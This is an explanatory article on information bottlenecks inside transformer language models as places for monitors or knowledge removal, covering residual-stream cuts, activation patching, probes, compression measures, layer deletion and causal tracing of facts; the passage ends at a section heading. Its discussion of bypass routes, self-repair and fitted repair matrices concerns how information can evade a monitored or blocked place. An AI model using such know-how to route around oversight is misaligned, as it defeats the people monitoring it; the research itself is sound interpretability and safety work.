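# Information bottlenecks inside neural networks as places to monitor and intervene

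## What counts as an information bottleneck inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, each of which produces a list of numbers. In work on monitoring and editing such networks, an information bottleneck is a small part of those numbers through which the information needed for a task has to pass. Suppose a language model answers questions about chemistry, and everything it has retrieved about a compound goes through one narrow place before it can affect the answer. An engineer could monitor that place or remove the knowledge there. Either approach could fail if the information has another route to the output. Large networks are often redundant, so the place that normally carries the information may not be the only one that can. If someone blocks the supposed bottleneck and the information still reaches the output by another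 route, that route is a bypass.

### The transformer and its residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and then revises these vectors in a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in terms of a residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

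Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head gives the current position and the earlier ones a weight, takes a weighted sum of their (linearly transformed) vectors, and adds the result to the current position's stream. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer k computes

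h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attention(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLP(h′ₖ)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the model draws the next token from them.

The plus signs in the two equations complicate the search for bottlenecks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, expand the equations to show that the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Information in the stream can therefore bypass any block. Ferrando and colleagues show this in a simplified transformer with two layers of one attention head each. Its output splits into four paths: past both heads, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. In this simplified picture, each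 further layer doubles the number of paths, so ten layers would give 1,024.

### Every layer is a cut

Take the residual-stream vectors at all positions after layer k. The later layers have nothing else to work from, so no information about the input can reach the output without crossing this set. A set of activations that separates input from output in this way is a cut, and a transformer has one at every layer. (This holds for a single forward pass, the calculation of one next token. When the model writes a longer text, each new token goes back in as input, and the written words become a channel of their own.)

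The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Y depends on X only through some intermediate H, then I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; H). This result, the data processing inequality, means that later steps can rearrange or lose information about X but cannot restore it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applies the inequality to the last steps of a model, from final vector to scores to chosen answer, and warns that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the information was missing from the scores. A model might always rank the same candidate first, and so answer wrongly half the time, while the second candidate's score tracks the right answer exactly. In that case, the information is lost only when the model picks the top score.

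The inequality alone is not a useful test for a bottleneck, because any layer would pass it, including layers with far more capacity than the prompt needs. In a model with vectors of 4,096 values, a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives a cut of 4,096,000 numbers, or about 65.5 million bits of storage at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the whole prompt holds at most 17,000 bits. Even the vector at a single position has 65,536 bits of raw storage, almost four times what the prompt needs.

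Raw room overstates what a model can put to use, but the information really does seem to be there. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard transformers, for all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values, two different prompts never produce the same vector at the last position. Training by gradient descent preserves the property. Billions of comparisons on six language models turned up no collision. Given the vectors at all positions of one layer, their algorithm also recovered the exact prompt, by trying vocabulary items one position at a time until the computed vector matched the observed one. (The proof concerns exact real numbers, and deliberate rounding can break it.)

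Much of this information is also easy to extract. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. The answer needs only one bit, but simple classifiers trained on the residual stream recovered nearly every attribute of the scene with near-ceiling accuracy, including the colours and number of background objects, which were irrelevant to the question. The two scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly carried information about things that alter the answer, such as added image noise, and wider sets of top scores revealed more. Since the information is present almost everywhere in the network, its presence cannot be the criterion for a bottleneck.

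### Narrow in what, and five tests

A useful bottleneck is a small part of the cut. It can be small because it covers few positions. At some layer, all the information that distinguishes two prompts may sit at one or two tokens. This is always the case after the last layer, since the scores for the next token depend only on the final position's vector. A bottleneck can also be small because it covers few directions. A direction is one axis in the space of activations, and several directions span a subspace. If ten directions out of 4,096 carry the relevant information, the bottleneck is about a quarter of one percent of the vector, though it may be repeated at each of a thousand positions.

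All information passes through every layer, so a bottleneck in layers is a short range of layers in which the network performs a particular operation, such as moving a fact from the position of a name to the position of the answer. Once the move is complete, intervening at the name's position has no effect. A bottleneck can also consist of a few components, such as attention heads or MLP blocks. These components never carry all the information, because the residual stream bypasses them, but they can be the only ones that perform a particular operation. For example, if only one head copies a name from position 5 to position 20, the name can reach position 20 only through that head.

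Five tests separate a place worth watching from one that merely contains the information.

| Test | What has to hold | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Changing this part alone carries the behaviour over | Copy its values from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not |
| Necessary | Corrupting this part alone breaks the behaviour | Copy in values from a run without the behaviour, or ablate the part |
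| Narrow | The part is a small share of the cut | Count values; compare with random parts of equal size |
| Hard to bypass | No other route takes over | Block the part, look for compensation, then train the model further |
| Readable | An observer can tell what is passing | Apply a simple classifier or a readout into words |

A whole layer passes the tests of sufficiency and necessity by construction, but fails the test of narrowness. How much each test matters also depends on the use. A monitor is useless unless someone can read the place being monitored, but removing knowledge from a place doesn't require being able to read it.

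### Patching and the recovery score

Activation patching is the standard experiment for testing sufficiency and necessity. The experimenter replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding one from another run and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, illustrates this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its activations, runs the second as a baseline, and then runs the second again with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved activation carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks.

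The direction of copying matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the run with the behaviour of interest clean and the other corrupted. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests sufficiency. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run ("noising") tests necessity. Neither result implies the other. To compare experiments, researchers put the result on a common scale:

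recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here each term is some measure of the output, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.25 after denoising one activation. Recovery is then (2.25 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored everything. Patching a full layer at all positions always gives 1, as follows from the cut argument. In a noising experiment, the same formula measures how much of the behaviour survived.

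Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the score can mislead. If a patch wrecks the model so that it no longer favours either city, the logit difference becomes 0 and recovery comes out at 3/7, or 0.43, although the patch brought in no information about Paris. Checking each logit separately exposes this. They still trust the logit difference more than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and of corruption could change which components a study picks out.

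A patch also tests only the contrast between its two prompts, so it identifies bottlenecks only for that contrast. For example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country can reveal components that handle the person, but not components that only encode that the answer should be a country.

### Two routes for one bit

Redundancy badly distorts these experiments, as a toy network can show. The network receives one bit, b, copies it along two routes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either route carries a 1. The clean input is b = 1 and the corrupted input is b = 0, so recovery equals the output after patching.

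Copying A from the clean run into the corrupted one fully restores the output to 1, so A looks like the place where the bit must pass. But corrupting A in the clean run leaves the output at 1, because route B still carries a 1, so A looks irrelevant. The same two results hold for B. Someone who ablated the routes one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network has no others. The output drops to 0 only when A and B are corrupted together. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast this OR gate with an AND gate, where the output needs both routes; the table adds a network that averages the two.

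| Intervention | A OR B | A AND B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A into corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clean A and B into corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted A into clean run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted A and B into clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results also depend on which prompt the experimenter labels clean. If b = 0 becomes the clean input, the OR and AND columns swap, so the same route can change from fully sufficient to quite useless, or the reverse.

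In the OR network, deleting route A doesn't change what the network can do. Monitoring A works better, because the monitor reads the bit correctly unless further training leaves only route B carrying it.

Real transformers have routes of this kind, and some are inactive until they are needed. Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for an earlier one that a researcher has removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the logit of the right answer would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Ablation can also overstate a component's importance. Overwriting an activation with zeros may push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case the damage is weak evidence of what the activation carried.

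Components that act in series cause a milder confusion. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because everything upstream has already fed into it. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda write that a patch sufficient to restore the answer marks a "cross-section of the circuit". A search for bottlenecks looks for such a cross-section, but finding one doesn't show whether a second circuit runs in parallel.

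### Reading a property does not show that the model uses it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Probes take little compute, and a monitor built on one may need only accurate readings. But probes are weak evidence about how information travels through the network, because the property may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may have picked up something correlated with the property instead.

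Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether models use the information that probes can decode from them, on a task where the right computation is known. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. On harder versions of the task, probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream (their predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth), but ablating the directions they found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014. Patching at the closing bracket gave a recovery of 0 before the second layer's attention and 1 directly after it.

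The same study also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model uses a property. Ablating the decodable directions in the stream had little effect, but further interventions indicated that they helped compute where attention goes. As with the OR gate, redundant copies or other pathways can fill in for a removed property, so Barez and colleagues conclude as a general rule that the model may have used the property even when behaviour survives its removal.

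Testing whether a probe can read information from activations requires a different experiment from testing whether the network needs that information. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count well from some final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. Patching some middle-layer activations flipped the answer, although probes recovered little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features most aligned with the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. Features chosen partly by their actual activity flipped behaviour nearly three times as often.

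### The older information bottleneck theory

The phrase "information bottleneck" had a different meaning first. Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced it around 2000 as a principle for compressing data. Given an input X and a target Y, the best representation T keeps what X reveals about Y and drops the rest. As Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, set it out, T should minimise

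I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

β sets how much weight each bit of information about Y gets relative to compression. When β is near zero, the best T keeps no information, and as β grows large, T keeps everything that helps predict Y.

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that each layer of a deep network is such a T. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked both quantities during training, in a small network whose layers narrow from 12 units to 2. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about the target, and then a long compression phase, in which the layers lose information about the input. They attributed the compression to the randomness of the training method and argued that it explains why deep networks do well on new data.

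Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argued that none of the three claims holds in general. Their central objection was to how the information was measured. In a deterministic network with continuous values, I(X; T) is typically infinite, so researchers have to round the activations to get a finite number. The original experiment used the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and sorted activations into 30 bins between those limits. As weights grow in training, activations pile up in the two end bins and the measured information falls, approaching one bit for a single neuron. When Saxe and colleagues switched to ReLU, a common function without an upper limit, the compression phase disappeared. Networks that did not compress could still generalise, and training without random sampling produced the same curves. Layers did show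 one kind of compression, losing information about irrelevant parts of the input, but this happened during fitting rather than afterwards.

The dispute is not fully settled. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that found compression with ReLU when the task mixes relevant and irrelevant information. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, reports a case where compression appeared only when training also penalised large weights. Conklin and colleagues used a gentler form of rounding and saw the two phases in the training of a large language model. Compression in this sense seems to occur in some set-ups, and its size always depends on how finely one measures.

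Tishby's quantities describe a whole layer, so they don't directly show where a monitor should go. They leave out which positions or directions carry the information and whether a spare copy exists. In the toy network, the layer made up of A and B holds one bit about the input, and it would still hold one bit if the network were designed without route B. Tishby's measure is the same for both designs, but blocking A stops the bit only in the one without B.

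## Compression across depth and the layers a model can do without

Research on large language models has mostly replaced Tishby's quantities with measures of the shape of a layer's activations. Several of these measures change sharply in the middle of the network, which some researchers interpret as a bottleneck made of whole layers. Other researchers delete layers and record what the model can no longer do. Both approaches provide weaker evidence about where information has to pass than they seem to.

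### The entropy valley

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured compression with matrix-based entropy. Take the residual-stream vectors of all N tokens of a prompt at one layer, and stack them as the rows of a matrix Z. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of ZZᵀ describe how the total squared length of the vectors divides among perpendicular axes. If pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ is the share of axis i, the entropy is

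S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

S is one of a family of entropies, and the one they mostly use. It is 0 bits when all the vectors lie along one line. It reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when the N vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. For a 100-token prompt, that is about 6.6 bits.

In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, this entropy dipped strongly in the middle layers and recovered in later ones. Skean and colleagues call the dip a compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models. BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, kept high entropy throughout. Of five image models, only the one that predicts an image patch by patch had a valley. Skean and colleagues therefore attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it, and describe it as an information bottleneck.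 *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found that entropy also starts high, drops and rises again in the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

The middle layers also produced the most useful summaries of a text. On 32 tasks such as classification and clustering, some intermediate layer beat the last one almost every time, by 2% to 16% on average. This fits the idea that the model has by then discarded noise and kept the meaning. That idea fits less well with the finding that the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks were only mildly compressed, and that entropy fell sharply only after the model added them to the residual stream. This suggests that something in the stream itself dominated the measurement.

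### One very long vector

That something is a handful of massive activations, values thousands of times larger than their neighbours. They sit at a few token positions, usually the marker that opens every text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such values force the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the summed squared length of all the others, and α a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the others line up with the first. Then λ₁ ≥ M + αR. Writing c for M/R, the largest axis has a share of at least

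p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

Suppose a prompt has 101 tokens, the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, and all 101 are at right angles. Then M is 10,000 and R is 100 (in units of an ordinary vector's squared length), so c is 100, α is 0 and p₁ is 0.99. The entropy is 0.15 bits out of a possible 6.66, which suggests near-total compression only because the first vector is so long. Without the first token, the entropy of the rest is 6.64 bits, the maximum for a hundred vectors.

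Real models behave much like this example. Across six of them, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy fell at the layer where the first token's vector grew sharply in length (the changes in the two correlated at −0.9). In Pythia-410M this happened at layer 5 whatever the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, they then zeroed only what the first layer's MLP block adds at the first position, and entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Some other models build up their massive activations in several steps, and in those the valley disappeared only when the researchers ablated every step.

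The same intervention removed attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of a head's attention but contribute little to its output. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to move. Many heads put it on the first token, whose contribution is close to zero, and so add almost nothing to the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, the share of heads doing this fell from at least 0.85 to 0 after the ablation. But the link between sinks and massive activations depends on the architecture. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing how the network rescales activations can suppress the massive values without removing the sinks.

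Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that a model mixes information across positions in roughly its first 20% of layers, mostly stops mixing until about 85% of the way through, and refines its prediction in the remaining layers. If so, the middle layers would restrict how much information moves between tokens, which is closer to a bottleneck than the entropy valley is. But the strength of the attention sinks in those layers varies with the prompt, and less movement between positions doesn't reduce the information the residual stream already holds at each one.

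The massive values carry little information about the prompt, since they are nearly the same for every input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Excluding the first token position cut that direction's share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so the effect there isn't confined to one token.

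Delisle and Tan also showed that variance can be a very poor measure of content. They trained sparse autoencoders, tools that rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that direction has a share w of the variance and is rebuilt almost exactly, the fraction of variance missed outside it is about 1/(1 − w) times the fraction missed overall, here roughly 890 times. Keeping only the dominant direction would preserve nearly all the variance but probably lose most of what distinguishes one prompt from another.

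### Intrinsic dimension peaks where entropy is low

Intrinsic dimension, another measure of compression, changes the opposite way. It is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. A curled-up sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated it from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a given radius grows as the radius to the power d, so including twice as many neighbours requires multiplying the radius by about 2^(1/d). This factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so measuring it gives d.

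Cheng and colleagues ran five models of about 7 billion parameters on batches of 10,000 text snippets, each 20 tokens long, and collected the vector at the last token of each snippet. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 at every layer, although the vectors have 4,096 values. It peaked in the middle, between about layer 6 and layer 20 of 32 in most of the models. The peak shrank when the researchers shuffled the words and was absent in untrained models, so it seems to depend on the model processing the language. Probes began to do well on questions of syntax and meaning at roughly the same depth as the peak. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replicated the peak in six models. Sentences with nested clauses had a higher intrinsic dimension than equally long ones that joined their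 clauses with "and".

Low entropy and high intrinsic dimension can hold at the same layer because they describe different sets of vectors:

| | Matrix-based entropy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors compared | All tokens of one prompt | The last token of many prompts |
| Effect of one huge vector at the first token | Dominates the result | None, since the set leaves it out |
| Effect of a large component shared by all vectors | Lowers the result | None, since distances stay the same |
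| Typical pattern in the middle layers | Valley | Peak |

A third estimate, which holds token position fixed, shows no valley. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's activations across 262,144 sentences and found that it rose with depth at any given position.

An intrinsic dimension of 10 means that ten coordinates describe the set of activations locally. If the set curves, those coordinates correspond to different directions for different texts, and the whole set can spread over hundreds of directions. A monitor that reads only ten fixed directions would then miss some of the information.

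### Predictive information can seem to vanish

Entropy and dimension measure all the variation in the activations, including variation that doesn't matter for a task. In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) tried to measure the task-relevant part directly by estimating the mutual information between the vector at the last position and the correct next token, in models they had fine-tuned on each task. The estimate typically rose through the early and middle layers, peaked before the last few, and then declined.

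One of Chang and colleagues' tasks was to continue arithmetic sequences hidden among random numbers. In GPT-2 Small, the estimate reached 0.27 at layer 10 of 12 and fell to 0.02 at layer 12. They also measured accuracy at each layer by letting the model answer from that layer. Between layers 10 and 12, accuracy rose from 53% to 93% on the kinds of sequence used in training, but fell from 57% to 50% on unfamiliar kinds. They infer that the middle layers hold information that generalises and that the last layers increasingly memorise.

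The drop to 0.02 can't be a real loss of information about the answer. The output depends only on the last position's vector after layer 12, and from that vector the model picks the right number out of 13 in 93% of familiar cases. If the 13 answers are equally common, Fano's inequality implies that the vector holds at least three bits about the answer. The estimator compares how the activations are arranged with how the answer tokens' input vectors are arranged, so its fall may show only that the last layers rearrange the information. The decline in accuracy on unfamiliar sequences is separate evidence and better supports the claim about memorisation, though the difference is only seven percentage points.

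None of these measurements identifies a small part of a layer through which task information must pass. Researchers have to intervene to learn whether the model needs a layer.

### Deleting layers

Deleting a layer from a transformer is easy because each layer only adds to the residual stream. The experimenter omits what layer k would add, so the next layer receives the stream unchanged (hₖ = hₖ₋₁), and then measures how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Most such studies remove layers to make models smaller and faster, which engineers call depth pruning.

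In 2024, several groups found that models could lose many layers with only a modest loss in performance. Andrey Gromov and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), removed the contiguous block of layers with the smallest angle between its input and output vectors. ShortGPT, a method by Xin Men and colleagues, scored each layer separately and removed the ones whose output was most similar to their input. *Mix-LN* (2024) summarises both as finding that the deeper layers are typically less essential.

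Later tests made the ShortGPT result look more fragile. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used its criterion to cut a quarter of the layers from LLaMA2-7B without retraining, and the model kept 88% of its average score on ten tests. The losses varied widely between tests. On one of the ten, the intact model had scored only 33%, about what guessing among three options gives, so there was little to lose. On a summarisation test, the score fell by half. Other models lost far more. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied ShortGPT to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Removing seven layers raised average perplexity from 8.5 to 67, and removing nine raised it above 2,000.

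Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied what the layers do by deleting each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models in turn, and by swapping neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, and swapping the last two was too in Pythia. Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so their order matters less than having them all. The researchers suspect that training produces many fairly shallow routes that work in parallel, as self-repair would also suggest.

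From these and other measurements they proposed four stages of inference:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join word pieces and names into units | Attention focuses on nearby tokens; deletion is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text | Probes improve, but the next-token prediction hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate tokens | From about halfway, more neurons promote particular tokens |
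| Residual sharpening | Remove leftovers and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They call the stages a hypothesis and say that the boundaries are fuzzy and that the stages describe averages over many kinds of token. The boundaries also differ from those in the other accounts. The switch at the halfway point falls inside the long middle phase that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe, and most of the peaks in intrinsic dimension span the halfway point.

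The second half of the network seems to do less new computation than the first. Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts used causal interventions in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) and found that layers in the second half do not build further on earlier intermediate results, and that the models did not use more depth on harder inputs. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed that Qwen-2.5 models under-use their depth, but notes that its measures are somewhat unstable.

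One proposed explanation for why late layers can be removed is an ordinary design choice. Most models rescale the copy of the stream that each block takes as input, but the stream itself can keep growing. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes the argument that deep layers then pass their input through almost unchanged. If so, a different design might make the late layers matter.

### Which layers are removable depends on the test

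Three studies from 2026 suggest that different tests do not generally agree on which of a model's layers are redundant, though they mostly should if some layers were simply redundant.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, used two criteria to choose which layers to delete from three models of about 8 billion parameters: perplexity on web text, and how strongly the model preferred the right answers to commonsense questions. The layers chosen by perplexity were mostly neighbours in the middle and later part of the network, while those chosen by the commonsense questions were spread over its whole depth.

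The consequences were drastic. In the version with the simplest search, Kim and colleagues deleted the seven layers that did the least damage individually. For Qwen3-8B, the set chosen by perplexity raised average perplexity from 16 to 25. The set chosen by questions raised it to 7,165, so the model could hardly predict text any more. But it still got 55% on multiple-choice and yes/no tests, down from 74%, where guessing would give about 38%. Someone who judged redundancy by those tests alone would have called several layers dispensable that the model badly needs for writing. (Kim and colleagues used only 64 text samples to choose the layers and a single random seed, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be noise.)

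The similarity between layers also depends on the architecture. Yun and colleagues compared the inputs of every pair of layers in five models. In Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, mainly nearby layers had similar inputs, while in Qwen models the similarity extended across much of the depth. The average similarity of two layers, converted from their score, was 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 in Qwen3-14B. They caution that similar activations don't mean that two layers do the same job. A large shared direction like the one Delisle and Tan found in Qwen-2.5-7B could also raise the similarity, but neither study tested this.

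In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) grouped layers into pairs and tested removing every combination, without search shortcuts. They removed up to six pairs in three models and up to four in a fourth, evaluating about 53,000 pruned models in all. Each model had three to five critical pairs, usually the earliest, whose deletion alone more than doubled perplexity, and every optimal choice kept them.

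Among the remaining groups, deleting two neighbours did more damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone. The extra damage faded as the groups got further apart, over a scale of three to six layers. When Su and colleagues deleted four or more groups, the best choice was therefore always to split the deletions into two or three separate runs of adjacent groups. Deleting the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher.

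As in the OR gate, neighbouring layers may partly back each other up, so deleting them one at a time would understate their combined contribution. Su and colleagues also replaced deleted layers with their average contribution. The extra damage from deleting layers together persisted, and they conclude that it comes from lost computation. Backup would explain this pattern, but so would two errors that make each other worse.

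They then added a repair. For each run of deleted layers, they fitted a matrix that approximates the run's effect from the output of the MLP block just before it. This needs some sample text but no retraining. With the repair, the best choice changed to a single block, or a block plus one more run. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which starts from a perplexity of 13.7, show how much the choice matters:

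| Layers deleted (of 32) | Best set without repair | The same set, repaired | Best set when a repair follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 32.5 | 28.3 |
| 12 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |

The studies disagree about how much a careful search helps. Kim and colleagues found that elaborate searches gained little over ranking layers one by one. In Su and colleagues' exhaustive tables, that simple ranking gave a perplexity 33% above the optimum for Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it for Gemma-3-4B, with four groups deleted and no repair. Su and colleagues have the stronger evidence for the models they cover, because they know the true optimum. In either case, whether a layer is redundant depends on the test, the other deletions and any repair that follows. Repair also makes layers easy to bypass, since a few fitted matrices made up for much of what a dozen missing layers had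 done, and anyone with the weights could add them.

### The skip connection and general upkeep

We can't infer whether task information passes through a layer from whether the model can do without that layer.

If deleting layer 20 of a 32-layer model changes almost nothing, that shows only that the model can do without what layer 20 adds. Everything that layers 1 to 19 put into the stream still reaches layer 21 through the skip connection, so the stream at layer 20 remains a complete cut, and a monitor attached there could work well. Deleting a removable layer is also a poor way to erase knowledge, because whatever earlier layers have retrieved stays in the stream.

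An indispensable layer may do nothing specific to the task. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. Without it, the later layers receive input unlike anything in training, and every ability fails at once. The early MLP blocks that write the massive activations are a clearer example. Delisle and Tan cite work in which removing individual weights that generate these values severely degraded a language model. Yet the values are almost the same for every prompt, so they can't indicate which chemical the user asked about. The model needs them for a more general purpose, such as giving attention heads somewhere to put their weight when they have nothing to contribute.

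Comparing the effects of deleting a layer across tasks helps distinguish general upkeep from task-specific work. If the deletion damages chemistry answers and unrelated text equally, the layer probably does something general. If chemistry suffers much more, the layer is a better candidate for task-specific work, although harder tasks may just be more fragile. Activation patching between two similar prompts separates the two more directly, because both runs contain the same upkeep, including nearly identical massive activations.

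## Tracing task information with activation patching

Researchers can trace a fact through a model by patching activations between two prompts that differ only in that fact. They have also traced grammatical features and whole tasks this way, and some of the routes they found are very narrow. But the components involved often change from prompt to prompt, and knowing where information passes is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

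### One fact from subject to answer

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The experimenter runs it normally and saves every activation, then runs it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le"), so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt names. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show a case in which this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In a third run, the experimenter keeps the noise but restores the saved activation at one layer and position:

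tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

Dividing the effect by the probability that the noise destroyed, here 0.922, gives the recovery score described earlier.

Meng and colleagues found two places where restoration worked. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found both again in newer models such as Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The early place is the last token of the subject ("le"), in the early and middle layers, where the effect comes mainly from MLP blocks. This makes sense because a position in these models cannot use information from later ones, so "le" is the first position with access to the whole name. The late place is the final position in the upper layers, where the effect comes mainly from attention. Some effect there is unavoidable because the model computes its prediction from that position.

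Causal tracing doesn't show how the information gets from "le" to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) studies this step with attention knockout, which sets the attention scores from the final position to chosen earlier positions to minus infinity in a range of layers. Softmax turns those scores into weights of zero, so no head in those layers can copy information directly from the chosen positions to the final one. The paper concludes that recall has three steps. First, early MLP blocks add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last subject token. For the Space Needle, these might include its city, its height and the year it opened. Second, information about the relation ("is in the city of") reaches the final position. Third, attention heads at the final position extract the matching attribute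 from the subject's vector.

This route is confined to a few token positions but spread across several layers. A single MLP block contributes too little to restore the answer, so Park and Jo restored ten neighbouring blocks at a time. In Llama-3-8B, restoring them at the last subject token recovered up to 86% of the lost probability for the one-third of facts the model was most confident about. A monitor there would also have to find the last subject token, because its position varies between prompts.

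### From a single link to scattered heads

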